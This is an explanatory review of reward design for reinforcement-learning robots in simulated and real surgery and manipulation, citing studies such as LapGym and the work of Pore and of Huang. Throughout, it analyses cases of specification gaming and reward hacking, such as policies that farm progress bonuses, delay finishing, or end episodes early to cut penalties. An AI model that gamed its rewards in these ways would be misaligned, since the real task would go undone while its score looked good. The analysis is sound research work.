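In training, the gripper always started from the same position. Tagliabue and colleagues tested the policy in simulation from 100 positions spread over the fat. After each grasp, they counted the tumour's pixels in the image from a simulated endoscope, but used the count only for evaluation.

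The tool reached the lifting point in every run, but the tumour was not always exposed. At least part of the tumour came into view when the gripper started above the free end of the fat. When the gripper started near the attached edge, it tended to grasp in the wrong place and the tumour stayed covered.

Tagliabue and colleagues use two standards of success. Their test procedure requires the tumour to become visible, but in the discussion they write that the policy "has correctly learned to perform the task" because it always reached the lifting point. They trace the failures to the reward, which did not penalise grasping far from the tumour and used no visual information. They planned to add a term for the amount of exposed surface.

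Whether this was specification gaming is debatable. The runs fit the definition, since the tool satisfied the reward while the tumour stayed hidden. But the policy was never trained from the starting positions where it failed, so training can't have favoured bad grasps over good ones there. The failures could be ordinary mistakes in unfamiliar situations. They also differ from goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward would fall in the new setting. Here the final reward stayed high because the formula couldn't account for the mistake. The 2020 study therefore shows that the reward was misspecified, but doesn't show that the policy learned to exploit it.

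The 2021 study by Pore and colleagues makes gaming a more likely explanation. They varied the starting position during training, but the policy trained with PPO still grasped near the attachment when it started there. In tests from 49 starting positions, the policy exposed an average of only 33 per cent of the tumour.

The reward formula suggests a reason. In this group's simulator, the fat sticks to the gripper as soon as they are within 2 mm of each other, and the penalty per step is smaller after the grasp than before it. In a hypothetical case, the gripper starts 7 mm above the fat and 50 mm from the tumour, and moves half a millimetre per step.

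- If it goes straight down, it spends 10 steps before the grasp at about −0.6 each, then 100 steps lifting at about −0.25 each. The total is −31.
- If it goes to the tumour first, it spends 100 steps before the grasp at about −0.6 each, then the same 100 steps lifting. The total is −85.

The episode ends when the gripper reaches the lifting point, so the reward lost by taking the longer route is never recovered. On these numbers, the worse grasp earns more total reward, and more training would only reinforce it. Pore and colleagues don't make this calculation, but they conclude that it can be hard to express a goal like tumour exposure by hand-tuning a reward.

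They had more success with 35 recorded demonstrations by an expert who always grasped near the tumour. A second neural network learned to distinguish the expert's movements from the policy's, and the policy was rewarded for movements that the network classified as the expert's. This reward had four times the weight of the original one in training. Average exposure rose to 84 per cent in simulation.

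On the real arm, the policy trained with demonstrations exposed 90 per cent of the tumour on average, and the PPO policy 38 per cent. The comparison overstates PPO's performance because Pore and colleagues left out its starting positions near the attachment, where grasping had torn the silicone fat. The reward didn't measure this serious failure either.

Pore and colleagues added a term for tumour exposure to the reward in a preliminary test and saw no significant improvement, contrary to the hope expressed in the 2020 paper. They suggest that the term gave too little guidance, because exposure is always zero until the gripper has grasped the fat and begun to lift it. The policy therefore has to choose where to grasp before the camera can show whether the choice was good.

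Later work on the same kind of task left visibility out of the reward formula. *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation* rewards the gripper for reaching a grasping point above the target and then an end point that gives the camera a good view, both chosen by the designers. The simulated tissue attaches to the gripper only near the chosen grasping point, so the policy can't collect the reward for lifting from a bad grasp. This works as long as the two points suit the patient. If the tissue lies differently, the gripper can reach both points without exposing the target.

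### A gripper rewarded for a clear view

Scheikl, Gyenes and colleagues (2021) rewarded visible pixels in *Cooperative Assistance in Robotic Surgery through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated part of a gallbladder removal with two instruments, each controlled by its own policy. A gripper already holds the gallbladder and has to lift it away from the liver, which uncovers a white sphere marking where to cut next. A hook that cuts with heat then has to touch the sphere.

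The hook's reward depended on its distance from the target and its collisions. The gripper's reward was a weighted sum of five measurements, which close off different shortcuts:

- Visible target pixels: the gripper gains by uncovering the target and loses by blocking the view with its own body.
- Obstructing tissue: the simulator counts the small elements of the gallbladder model that lie between the camera and the target. At the start the target is completely hidden, so its pixel count is zero whether the gripper has lifted the gallbladder a little or not at all. This count can fall before any of the target appears, which gives the policy something to learn from.
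- Lost grasp contacts: a hard pull could expose the target for a moment and then let the gallbladder slip. The policy loses reward as contacts fail, and losing all of them ends the attempt with a further penalty.
- Insertion depth: Scheikl and colleagues don't explain this term. It may keep the gripper from reaching too far into the abdomen.
- Collisions: the gripper loses reward for hitting anything except the gallbladder, so it can't improve the view by shoving the liver aside for free.

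Both policies also received a reward when the hook reached the target, but only if the target was visible, so the hook couldn't finish the task by reaching it out of sight underneath the gallbladder. Neither policy controlled the camera, so neither could gain pixels by moving it closer.

After training, the two policies completed 99.8 per cent of 500 simulated attempts, in 5.3 seconds on average. The hook touched the gallbladder for an average of only 0.3 simulation steps per attempt, and other kinds of collision were even rarer. This is good evidence that a reward that includes visible pixels can produce the intended behaviour in a simulator.

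However, the test mostly checked things that the reward already contained. Path length was an exception. Scheikl and colleagues report that the instruments travelled 11 to 34 per cent further under a policy than under a human, which they attribute to the reward ignoring path length and smoothness. A longer path is a minor fault, but the policies could also have learned harmful behaviour that neither the reward nor the test measured.

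Scheikl and colleagues adjusted the reward's weights by hand until they saw the behaviour they wanted, and say that a different task would need new adjustments. They don't describe what the policies did under the earlier weights. The reward used exact information about the scene from the simulator, including which pieces of tissue blocked the view, although the policies received only camera images.

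When the group built a longer version of the task for LapGym two years later, they kept a reward term for target visibility but set its default weight to zero. The policy instead earns reward for grasping the gallbladder and pulling it back, with a small penalty for the force it exerts. The target must still be visible for the policy to succeed, because the task ends only when the hook activates on a target that the camera can see. A policy therefore gains no reward for visibility until it has done the rest of the task. However, the visibility requirement gives little help early in training, and the image-based policies never learned the full sequence of grasping, lifting and touching.

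### Uncovering fruit

Robots that pick fruit face a similar problem, with leaves in place of fat. Subedi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Find the Fruit*, trained a simulated arm to push stems and leaves aside until a hidden fruit came into view. Their reward is a useful comparison because it comes almost entirely from pixels. If P is the number of fruit pixels that something is hiding, each step contributes:

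- 10 × (1 − P/1600), which rises as more of the fruit appears
- a bonus of 3 if P is 160 or less, which the researchers treat as full visibility
- a bonus of 20 if the fruit has stayed visible to that degree for at least 10 steps
- a small penalty for moving the arm once the fruit is visible
- a penalty of 5 if the robot collides with itself.

The bonus of 20 rewards a lasting view far more than a glimpse. Without it, a policy could score fairly well by knocking a leaf aside and letting it spring back. The penalty for movement encourages the policy to hold the arm still once it has exposed the fruit.

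The number 1,600 is the pixel count of a 40-by-40 square. Subedi and colleagues describe the main term as the hidden pixels divided by the fruit's pixels, but the formula divides by 1,600 however large the fruit appears. A true ratio wouldn't change with distance, but under the printed formula the robot would gain by moving the camera away, the opposite of the problem with counting visible pixels. Suppose a fruit fills the whole square and leaves hide all of it, so the main term is zero. At twice the distance, only 400 hidden pixels remain and the term rises to 7.5. At a little over three times the distance, fewer than 160 remain, and the completely hidden fruit would count as fully visible.

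The policy could not do this, because the camera was fixed and the fruit didn't move. If a robot steered its own endoscope, the same formula would reward it for backing away from the tumour.

The policy succeeded in 96.1 per cent of 20,000 simulated test runs, where success meant keeping at least 90 per cent of the fruit in view for more than 10 steps. Subedi and colleagues then ran the policy on a real arm with five artificial plants, and counted a trial as a success once the fruit was visible in five consecutive images. The policy succeeded in about 72 per cent of all 225 trials, with a rate of 86.7 per cent on the best plant and 28.9 per cent on a stiff, bushy one. They attribute the failures mainly to motors too weak to bend stiff stems and to errors in the depth images. None of the failures they describe involved a high score with the fruit still hidden.

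The reward does not account for damage to the plant. On the real robot, a separate controller kept the arm from pushing too hard, and a torn plastic leaf would have mattered little anyway. The same reward would not discourage a surgical robot from damaging the tissue it pushed aside, so the designer would have to add a measure of contact or force.

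## Contact and force penalties that teach a robot not to touch

Surgeons need to press and pull hard enough to do the job without injuring the tissue. *Tool-tissue forces in surgery* (Golahmadi, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 45 studies that measured these forces. Pulling on tissue held in an instrument's jaws took 3.65 newtons (N) on average, roughly the weight of a full drinks can, while forces on the retina always stayed below 0.01 N. Up to half of trainee surgeons' technical errors involve too much force.

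A robot whose reward ignores force can harm tissue. *Autonomous Soft Tissue Retraction Using Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists distorted and possibly damaged tissue among the failures of its trained policies, and suggests a negative reward for tissue damage as one remedy.

Several surgical rewards contain a contact penalty. In their safety study, Pore and colleagues subtract 1 from the reward at each step in which the robot's arm touches an organ, as much as the worst possible reward for distance. The penalty is the same for a light brush and a deep stab. Other penalties are tiny. *Learning Autonomous Surgical Irrigation and Suction with the da Vinci Research Kit* (2024) uses penalties of 0.001 and 0.03 for touching tissue, compared with a reward of 5 for finishing the task.

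A robot that never touches the patient gets a perfect score of zero for peak force, average force and number of collisions. But a robot can't retract tissue without touching it, so a perfect score in this task means that the robot has done nothing useful.

No surgical group appears to have published a case of a policy that learned to avoid touching tissue because contact lowered its score. The closest report is a remark about LapGym by Scheikl and colleagues, who warn that penalties can discourage a policy from trying the actions it needs to learn. They consider this especially likely when good and bad states look alike, as when scissors have to cut along a line without damaging the cloth on either side.

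In early experiments, they also ended an episode as soon as the policy broke a safety rule, and learning failed more often. They suspect reward hacking. A policy that loses a little reward at every step can lose less overall by taking one large penalty that ends the episode. For example, if the policy loses 0.01 at each step of a 500-step episode, doing nothing loses 5 in total, while stabbing the liver at once loses only the penalty of 1.

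In this invented example, the contact penalty encourages contact. Scheikl and colleagues give no figures and say only that reward hacking was "presumably" the cause, so their account is anecdotal. In all but one of LapGym's tasks, only success now ends an episode early.

### When staying away pays

Whether avoidance pays depends on the size of the penalty and on how well the robot can already do the task. In a constructed example, a retraction earns 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Each attempt presses on the tissue with 2 N for 10 steps, or 20 newton-steps, and the robot loses λ for each newton-step. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth on average

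p − 20λ

Staying away is worth 0, so an attempt pays only if λ is below p/20.

The force in this example is realistic. Rabinovich, Carroll and colleagues recorded nine operations for *Feasibility of intraoperative force quantification during robotic paraesophageal hernia repair* (2026) and found mean forces of about 1.5 to 3.6 N, depending on the patient and the stage of the operation. Multiplying force by time also has a precedent in *An in vivo analysis of safe laparoscopic grasping thresholds for colorectal surgery* (Barrie, Russell and colleagues, 2018), which multiplied the two to measure the accumulated load on pig colon grasped for 5 to 60 seconds.

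Early in training, a policy might succeed in 10 per cent of its attempts. Avoiding contact then earns more reward than attempting the task if λ is above 0.005. For a skilled policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, attempting the task earns more until λ reaches 0.045.

Suppose λ is 0.02, so that each attempt incurs 0.4 in force penalties. The skilled policy gains 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 per attempt. The beginner gets 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so training makes attempts less likely, and the policy may stop attempting the task before it becomes skilled. This is a learning trap, in which training settles on avoidance even though doing the task well would earn more reward.

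If λ is 0.06, even the skilled policy loses 0.3 per attempt. Assuming that no policy can do better than 90 per cent, staying away is the best policy under the reward, and more training won't help. The reward is misspecified if the designer wanted the retraction done. But if λ accurately reflected the harm to the patient, leaving the tissue alone would be the right decision.

The gripper hovers above the fat whether the policy is caught in a learning trap or the reward is misspecified. Better exploration can get a policy out of the trap, but a misspecified reward has to be changed. Only the misspecified case is specification gaming in the strict sense, because a trapped policy fails to maximize its reward, scoring 0 when 0.5 was available.

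A designer can test whether the reward itself teaches a robot to avoid contact by taking a policy that already does the task, perhaps one trained on demonstrations, and continuing to train it on the reward. If the policy gradually stops touching the tissue, the reward is probably at fault; otherwise, the original policy was probably stuck in a local optimum.

Many rewards also include a penalty for each step or for failure. The table shows how these penalties change the limits in the constructed example, assuming episodes of 100 steps, at most one attempt per episode and no discounting.

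| Addition to the reward | Beginner (p = 0.1) does better by staying away if λ is above | Skilled policy (p = 0.9) does better by staying away if λ is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Each step costs 0.005, and any attempt ends the episode | 0.0275 | 0.0675 |
| Each step costs 0.005, and only success ends the episode | 0.0073 | 0.0653 |
| A failed attempt costs 0.5 | Any value, even zero | 0.0425 |
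| Any episode without success costs 0.5 | 0.0075 | 0.0675 |

A time penalty lowers the return from hovering, so it raises both limits. It helps the beginner far more if a failed attempt also ends the episode, but this combination creates the problem that Scheikl and colleagues suspected in LapGym. With the numbers in the table, a policy with no chance of succeeding would still press on the tissue if λ were below 0.0225, because that would end the episode sooner.

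A penalty for failed attempts makes avoidance more attractive. With this penalty, a robot that is still learning the task scores higher by staying away, even if force is not penalized. If the penalty also applies to episodes in which the robot never tries, it encourages attempts instead.

The kidney reward that Pore and colleagues used also discourages hovering, since it subtracts at least 0.5 for every step before the grasp. That may be one reason they don't report contact avoidance.

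### The robot hand that wouldn't press a block

*Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zambelli and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest measured case of contact avoidance. Its goal was for robots to handle objects without breaking the objects or wearing out the robots. The simulated hand had five fingers, 20 motors and a touch sensor in each fingertip. If any finger pressed a block with more than 5 N, the hand received a reward of 1 and the episode ended.

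Huang and colleagues then added a penalty for impact, which they define as the increase in force from one step to the next:

m = max(0, next force − current force)

The penalty for an impact m at one fingertip is

m × (1 − a(m)), where a(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(2(m − 2)))

The function a(m) describes how acceptable an impact is. It is close to 1 for small impacts and close to 0 for large ones, so the penalty is only about 0.02 for an increase of 0.5 N but almost 5 for an increase of 5 N.

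These formulas can be used to check whether doing the task still earned more reward than avoiding contact. Suppose one finger presses straight down. If the force jumps from 0 to 5 N in a single step, the hand earns 1 for succeeding but loses almost 5, for a net reward of about −4. If the force rises by 0.5 N per step, the penalties over the half second add up to about 0.24, for a net reward of about 0.76. Gentle pressing therefore earns more than avoidance, and a policy that never touches the block has become stuck during training on a lower-reward behavior.

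The policy learned quickly with the task reward alone, but it hit the block hard. Adding the impact penalty made it avoid all contact. Huang and colleagues explain that the hand received the penalties before it had discovered the reward for pressing.

They tried to solve this by also rewarding surprise, meaning outcomes that a set of neural networks had predicted poorly. One version rewarded surprise about the hand's next position, movement and touch readings, and another rewarded surprise about the impact penalty. They compared both with an existing curiosity method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM).

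A second task used a fragile block. An impact above 3 N broke the block, ended the episode and brought a penalty of 0.5, while success brought a reward of 5. Huang and colleagues trained each version five times in simulation, with different random seeds.

| Reward | Ordinary block | Fragile block |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | Learned quickly, with hard impacts | Failed to learn |
| Task and impact penalty | Avoided contact | Did better than with the task reward alone |
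| Task, impact penalty and surprise about the hand's state | Avoided contact | Did better than with the task reward alone, but learned more slowly than with surprise about the penalty |
| Task, impact penalty and surprise about the penalty | Learned as quickly as with the task reward alone, with gentler impacts | Learned effectively |
| ICM | Failed to learn | Failed to learn |

Rewarding surprise about the hand's state probably failed because the robot could earn the reward without touching anything. In a separate experiment with no task reward, the robot trained with this reward explored unusual hand positions but made little contact.

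Surprise about the penalty pays only when there is a penalty, so the hand has to touch something to earn it. Huang and colleagues replaced the plain impact penalty with a mixture:

a′ × surprise + (1 − a′) × penalty

The penalty here is a negative number, and a′ is close to 1 when the penalty is small and close to 0 when it is large. A light touch therefore earns the reward for surprise and avoids most of the penalty, while a hard blow still receives nearly the full penalty. Early in training the networks can't predict the penalties well, so light touches bring a net reward, and the hand gets enough practice to discover gentle pressing.

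Huang and colleagues point out that a plain reward for surprise would have made violent impacts acceptable wherever the networks predicted them badly enough. The mixture limits this, but the designer still has to decide which penalties count as small. Counting larger penalties as small makes the task easier to learn but raises the average impact.

A hand can learn to avoid contact even without a force penalty. In the fragile block task, policies trained on the task reward alone broke the block a few times and then stayed away from it. If every touch ended in either success or a broken block, touching would increase the expected reward once the chance of success rose above 1 in 11, so this was probably another learning trap. The impact penalty helped because it penalized a slightly gentler blow less than a violent one, even if both broke the block.

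Huang and colleagues repeated both tasks on a real hand with a foam block, using three training runs for each version. Rewarding surprise about the penalty again worked best. The evidence that force penalties can teach a robot to avoid contact is therefore fairly strong, though it comes from a small number of runs on very simple tasks.

This penalty would be a poor guide to surgical safety because it applies only to increases in force. Holding tissue at 20 N incurs no penalty, and building up to 20 N in steps of 0.25 N adds up to a penalty of only about 0.6. Huang and colleagues suggest penalising total force in future work.

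Getting robots to make useful contact is still difficult. *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (2026) describes a severe exploration problem in which robots often have to reach rare contact states before they receive any informative reward. Several later designs address this by changing where, when or how the penalty applies.

### A smaller penalty near the grasping point

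In tissue retraction, the robot should touch the tissue at the grasping point and avoid brushing against it elsewhere. *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation* builds this into the collision penalty. While the gripper is touching the tissue before the grasp, each step adds

−w × (distance to the grasping point) / (size of the workspace)

The weight w rises from 0 to 10 during training. The ordinary reward for approaching the grasping point has the same form with a weight of 1, so once w reaches 10, a collision makes the distance penalty eleven times as large. The workspace measures about 243 mm from corner to corner, so a collision 50 mm from the grasping point then adds a penalty of about 2.1 per step, and one 5 mm away adds about 0.2, compared with a reward of 1 for a successful grasp.

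By the end of training, the policy succeeded every time in simulation. On a real da Vinci arm with a silicone sheet, it succeeded in 16 of 32 trials. Some of the failed trials timed out before the gripper reached the tissue's grasping point. Differences between the simulator and the real robot are a more likely cause than contact avoidance, because waiting loses reward at every step and the policy had no such problem in simulation.

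In other trials, the researchers stopped the robot because it was putting too much stress on the tissue. They note that the simulator's collision test is more permissive than reality. It checks only whether the gripper is inside a box drawn around the tissue's original shape. If the tissue bulges or folds outside the box, the gripper can press on it there without a penalty.

Because the penalty depends on distance rather than force, the robot can also press hard near the grasping point with little penalty. The reward has no contact or force term after the grasp, so a policy could pull the tissue until it tore and still earn full reward for reaching the end point. The researchers don't report a policy that exploited any of these gaps.

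### Penalising only excessive force

Another approach is to penalise only the force above a threshold, so that moderate contact carries no penalty. *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Two Device Navigation of Cerebral Vessels* (Robertshaw, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) used such a penalty for a simulated robot that steers a wire and a catheter through the brain's arteries towards a blood clot. At each step where the force at the wire's tip exceeds 0.85 N, the robot loses 0.01 times the excess. It also loses 0.005 at every step and gains 1 for reaching the target.

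Under this reward, the robot has little reason to avoid contact. A robot that does nothing for the full 200 steps of an episode loses 1, a time penalty of 0.005 per step. The highest force in any evaluation was 1.0 N, for which the force penalty is only 0.0015 per step, less than a third of the time penalty.

Robertshaw and colleagues tested the policies on vessels from two patients excluded from training. When they added the force penalty to a reward based on distance and success, the success rate fell from 93 to 78 per cent. When they added it to a reward that also included a model learned from demonstrations, success rose from 88 to 96 per cent. Average tip force fell in both cases.

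They suggest that the second combination balanced its reward terms better. Some of the difference could also be due to chance in training, since they compared only the best model for each reward. The drop to 78 per cent isn't good evidence of contact avoidance either, because that policy's successful runs were faster, averaging 4.5 seconds compared with 8.1 without the penalty.

A threshold lets the robot press just below the limit indefinitely without penalty. Under this reward, it could apply 0.84 N throughout the procedure. Robertshaw and colleagues set the limit slightly above the highest force in demonstrations by a robotics engineer using a keyboard. Better figures are hard to find. *Comparison of learning curves and cross-over effects using articulating laparoscopic instruments* notes that validated safe limits for force in living tissue are lacking.

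The location of the sensor also matters. Robertshaw and colleagues measured force only at the tip of the wire, so a policy could press the rest of the wire against the vessel wall without a penalty. Similarly, the six-legged robot walked on its elbows with no recorded foot contact.

On a real robot, a force penalty also depends on the sensor's range. Rabinovich and colleagues' instruments measure accurately between 0.6 and 6.5 N but may under-report higher forces. A penalty that started at 7 N might never apply, and one that started at 5 N might stop growing at around 6.5 N, so a 15 N pull would be penalized no more than a 7 N pull. This would matter in practice because peak forces reached the sensor's limit in nearly all the operations during three of the four stages.

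### Penalising too little force as well

A robot has much less reason to avoid contact if it also loses reward for pressing too lightly. Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026) use this method for industrial robots in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*. Their policy takes movement commands from another program and adjusts the joints so that the robot yields when it meets resistance. They trained it on simulated springs, planes and rails.

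A switch called compliance mode tells the policy whether it should yield to contact. When the switch is off, force doesn't affect the reward. When it is on and one of the virtual surfaces is active, the robot loses at each step

0.02 × |force − desired force| + 0.02 × (force above the threshold)

The desired force is the force that the commanded position would produce, capped at 1 N below the threshold. If the threshold is 10 N and the command is to press firmly, the desired force is 9 N. The penalty is then zero for pressing with 9 N, 0.10 for pressing with 12 N, and 0.18 for not touching the surface. The reward also moves the target position back towards the surface if following the command exactly would require too much force.

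In a simulated box-lifting task, the policy kept the force at or below its 2 N threshold even when commanded to push the hands far into the box. On a real arm inserting pegs into holes with a 0.02 mm tolerance, it succeeded in 36 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the error in the hole's estimated position. A conventional controller succeeded in at most 22 per cent, and its average force was more than twice as high.

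The estimated force still peaked at 40 N in one trial, although the threshold for the insertion task was 10 N. The training reward uses the average force over each fiftieth of a second, so it can understate a very short spike.

The switch could create a new loophole if a policy controlled it and earned this reward. The policy could then turn the switch off and avoid the force penalty however hard it pressed. During training, the simulator sets the switch, and the policy can't change it.

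An automatic switch can have the opposite problem. In one test, Nguyen and colleagues ran a trained policy with compliance mode turned on whenever the estimated force exceeded 1 N. If a designer used the same rule to calculate rewards during training, a robot that never touched the surface would never trigger the penalty for pressing too lightly, so it could again avoid contact without being penalized.

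*Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) compares two rewards that treat weak contact differently. The first increases with contact strength up to a maximum and doesn't penalise pressing harder, so a policy could crush an object and still get the full reward. The second penalises excessive force, a weak grip, slipping and deformation. Its weak-grip penalty applies only while the robot is holding something, so a robot might avoid it by never picking anything up.

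Designers can also reward contact directly. *One Demonstration, Many Objects* (2026) includes a reward for keeping the fingers in contact with an object over time, alongside a reward for the task. This encourages a steady grip, but if the contact reward is too large, the robot may earn the most reward by holding the object and never finishing the task, like the robot arm that held its brick instead of stacking it.

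### Introducing the penalty gradually

A curriculum makes a task harder, or its rules stricter, as training proceeds. In the sim-to-real study, the weight on collisions starts at zero, so early contact is not penalized. The policy learned to grasp after about 200,000 steps, when the weight was 0.2, and learned the full retraction after about 2 million steps, when it was 2. It made many unsafe movements at first, but fewer as the weight rose towards 10. Scheikl and colleagues recommend the same approach in their discussion of LapGym.

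In the constructed example, λ has to stay below p/20 throughout training, where p is the policy's chance of success, so the penalty should rise only as the policy improves. At a 50 per cent chance of success, the limit is 0.025. If the designer eventually raises λ above 0.045, even the skilled policy earns more reward by staying away, and further training may undo what it has learned. A curriculum can therefore get a policy past a learning trap, but it can't fix a final reward that favours avoidance.

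Early training can also leave unwanted behaviour that persists. In *Learning Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation Skills via Privileged Action* (2025), a simulated robot first trained with collisions between itself and the table turned off, so it could pass through the table. After the researchers restored the collisions, the robot often still tried to push into the table, though frequent rewards for progress helped it adapt. A surgical policy first trained without a force penalty could similarly learn to shove tissue aside and keep doing so after the penalty was added.

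Another way to provide early practice is to start some episodes with the robot already in contact, so it doesn't have to find every useful contact by chance. *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* uses a wide range of such starting positions, along with a curriculum, and reports better learning than with other ways of choosing starting positions. But a surgical policy trained this way might learn to pull tissue it already holds and still avoid reaching for it, so the designer should also test it with the gripper starting clear of the tissue.

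## Rewards for distance, progress and simulated events

Reward shaping most often means adding a bonus for getting closer to the target. But a robot may be able to collect the same bonus repeatedly without finishing the task, which researchers sometimes call farming the reward.

### Farming a progress bonus

In a constructed example, a gripper starts 30 mm from its target and moves 1 mm per step, for at most 1,000 steps. It earns 1 point for each millimetre it moves closer, with no penalty for moving away, and 100 points for reaching the target, which ends the episode.

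Going straight to the target earns the gripper 30 + 100 = 130. Stepping forward and back for the whole episode earns 1 on every second step, for a total of 500. Stepping back and forth for 970 steps and then going to the target earns 485 + 30 + 100 = 615. A test that recorded only whether the gripper reached the target would count this last policy as a success.

These totals ignore discounting. Under the same reward formula, the discount factor can determine whether endless stepping earns more than the direct route. With a discount factor of 0.995, the direct route returns about 114 and endless stepping about 100. With a factor of 0.999, the direct route returns about 127 and endless stepping about 316.

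*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes the best-known real case, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for progress as it learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The program learned to ride in small circles near the start, because riding away from the goal carried no penalty.

The simplest repair is to charge for moving away at the same rate. If d is the distance to the target, each step then earns the old distance minus the new one, and the sum over an episode is

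(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_T₋₁ − d_T) = d₀ − d_T

When the rewards are summed, all the distances except the first and last cancel, just as the intermediate pixel counts did. The gripper earns 30 for reaching the target by any route and nothing for a loop that returns to where it began.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this cancellation into a theorem that also covers discounting. Let R be the original reward and F the shaping reward that the designer adds to it. If a step takes the robot from state s to state s′, the shaping reward should be

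F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor used in training, and Φ, called the potential, is a number that depends only on the state. A natural choice for a reaching task is minus the distance to the target. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero in the state that ends the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the robot started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount. The same policies are therefore best with and without the shaping reward. In a task that never ends, the first term approaches zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

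Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any shaping reward without this form, there is some task in which adding it changes which policy is best. A designer who knows the task well may be able to use another formula safely, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee that the best policy will stay the same.

The theorem assumes that the designer has set the final potential to zero. If a time limit ends the episode before the gripper reaches its target, part of the first term remains, and the policy gets a small reward for the gripper's position at that moment.

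The theorem also means that shaping preserves any faults in the original reward. If R gives full marks for lifting fat to a target point while the tumour stays covered, the shaped version will too. Potential-based shaping would have helped with the flipped Lego brick, though. Popov and colleagues rewarded the robot at every step for having the brick off the table. A potential based on the brick's height would have given one small bonus for flipping it, and stacking would still have been the best policy.

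### Progress and holding rewards in LapGym

The LapGym paper by Scheikl and colleagues lists the default reward weights for all 12 of its surgical tasks, so readers can check them for loopholes. In the simplest task, an instrument has to reach a point. The reward at each step is −1 times the distance to the point plus −10 times the change in that distance, and arriving adds 100. Moving 1 mm away lowers the reward by as much as moving 1 mm closer raises it, so stepping back and forth gains almost nothing.

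LapGym's reward differs slightly from the theorem's formula because it leaves out γ. With LapGym's γ of 0.995 and a potential of −10d, the formula gives 10d − 9.95d′ for a step from distance d to d′, while LapGym gives 10d − 10d′. LapGym therefore adds a penalty of 0.05d′ for being far away, which pushes the robot in the same direction as the plain distance penalty and does no harm.

LapGym treats several events in the same way. A policy earns 10 for a new grasp on the gallbladder and is penalized 10 for losing it. In a threading task, it earns 10 for passing the rope through a loop and is penalized 20 for letting it slip out. It therefore can't build up reward by repeatedly grasping and releasing, or threading and unthreading.

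Rewards for remaining in a good state are harder to balance. In one task, the robot must slip a loop of thread over a tube and tighten it around a marking. The reward includes a term for the overlap between the loop and the marking, to help the policy learn a subtle difference between success and failure. Scheikl and colleagues report that if this term is too large, the policy maximises the overlap and doesn't finish the task, because finishing would end the episode and stop the reward. This is specification gaming in a simulated surgical task, although they give no figures for how often it occurred.

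Finishing the task earns a reward of 100. With a discount factor of 0.995, delaying this by one step reduces its value by 100 × (1 − 0.995) = 0.5. An overlap reward of more than 0.5 per step is therefore too large, because the robot gains by waiting, and gains again by waiting at the next step.

Scheikl and colleagues suggest penalizing time or movement, but warn that this adds more weights to tune. They also suggest shrinking the shaping rewards during training until only the reward for success is left. Another option, based on the theorem, is to use the overlap as a potential. The robot would then gain reward when the overlap increases and lose reward when it decreases, and would get no steady reward for holding the loop in place.

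The gallbladder task appears to have a similar loophole. Success earns 200, so each step of delay reduces the return by about 1. LapGym's formula adds up all the features at every step, and having the gallbladder in the gripper has a weight of 20. If the holding term works as the formula implies, a policy could earn far more by holding the gallbladder and keeping the cutting hook just short of its target until time has almost run out. The hook would have to stay close because distance from the target also reduces the reward.

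This loophole exists in theory, but policies with access to exact positions completed the full sequence of grasping, lifting and touching in roughly 40 per cent of attempts, so they didn't all stop at holding. Scheikl and colleagues don't describe what happened in the other attempts.

The published learning curves show success rates but not reward, so gaming can't be distinguished from incomplete learning. Success at placing a soft ring on a peg rose to 80 per cent, fell to 60 per cent and then recovered. The policy may have been earning more reward as it did worse, or training may have been unstable. In the loop task, success ranged from 0 to 40 per cent, but the simulation was so slow that training covered less than a tenth of the planned steps. Incomplete learning could explain much of the low success rate.

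Scheikl and colleagues ran one check on the reward. Policies given exact positions learned to steer the camera and hook to a target, so the reward was good enough to teach the task. The policies that failed were more likely held back by the images than by the reward.

LapGym also penalises a policy for being "stuck" while it pulls tissue into place. If a designer defined "stuck" as barely moving, a robot could avoid the penalty by trembling on the spot. Scheikl and colleagues do not report any policy doing this.

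### Washing and suctioning blood

In the simulator built for *Learning Autonomous Surgical Irrigation and Suction with the da Vinci Research Kit*, blood and rinsing liquid consist of small particles. One policy sprays liquid on a clot to dilute it, and another sucks the liquid away. Their main rewards are:

| Reward term | Irrigation | Suction |
|---|---|---|
| Each particle newly diluted or removed | 0.2 | 0.03 |
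| Finishing the task | 5 | 5 |
| Change in horizontal distance to the clot or the nearest liquid | 10 | 5 |
| Spray on near the clot, or off when far from it | 0.02 | None |
| Spray off near the clot, or on when far from it | −0.05 | None |

The paper doesn't make clear whether the reward penalises moving away. Its text describes a reward for moving closer, while its table lists a change in distance, which would normally include a penalty for moving away. If only moving closer counts, a policy could collect reward by moving back and forth, but small movements would earn little. An irrigation episode lasts up to 20 seconds, with ten decisions a second. If the simulator measures distance in metres, stepping 1 mm forward and back for the whole episode would earn about 1, compared with the trained irrigation policy's average of 23.9.

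Penalizing movement away from the target creates a different problem for the suction policy, because its target changes. Once the tool has emptied the nearest pool, the next one may be 50 mm further away. With distance measured in metres, that jump would reduce the reward by 0.25, as much as the policy receives for removing about eight particles. A policy might then get more reward by leaving a few particles behind. On the real robot, the suction policy did sometimes abandon a pool or fail to reach one, but this rarely happened in simulation, and the researchers suspect that differences between the simulated and real scenes were the cause.

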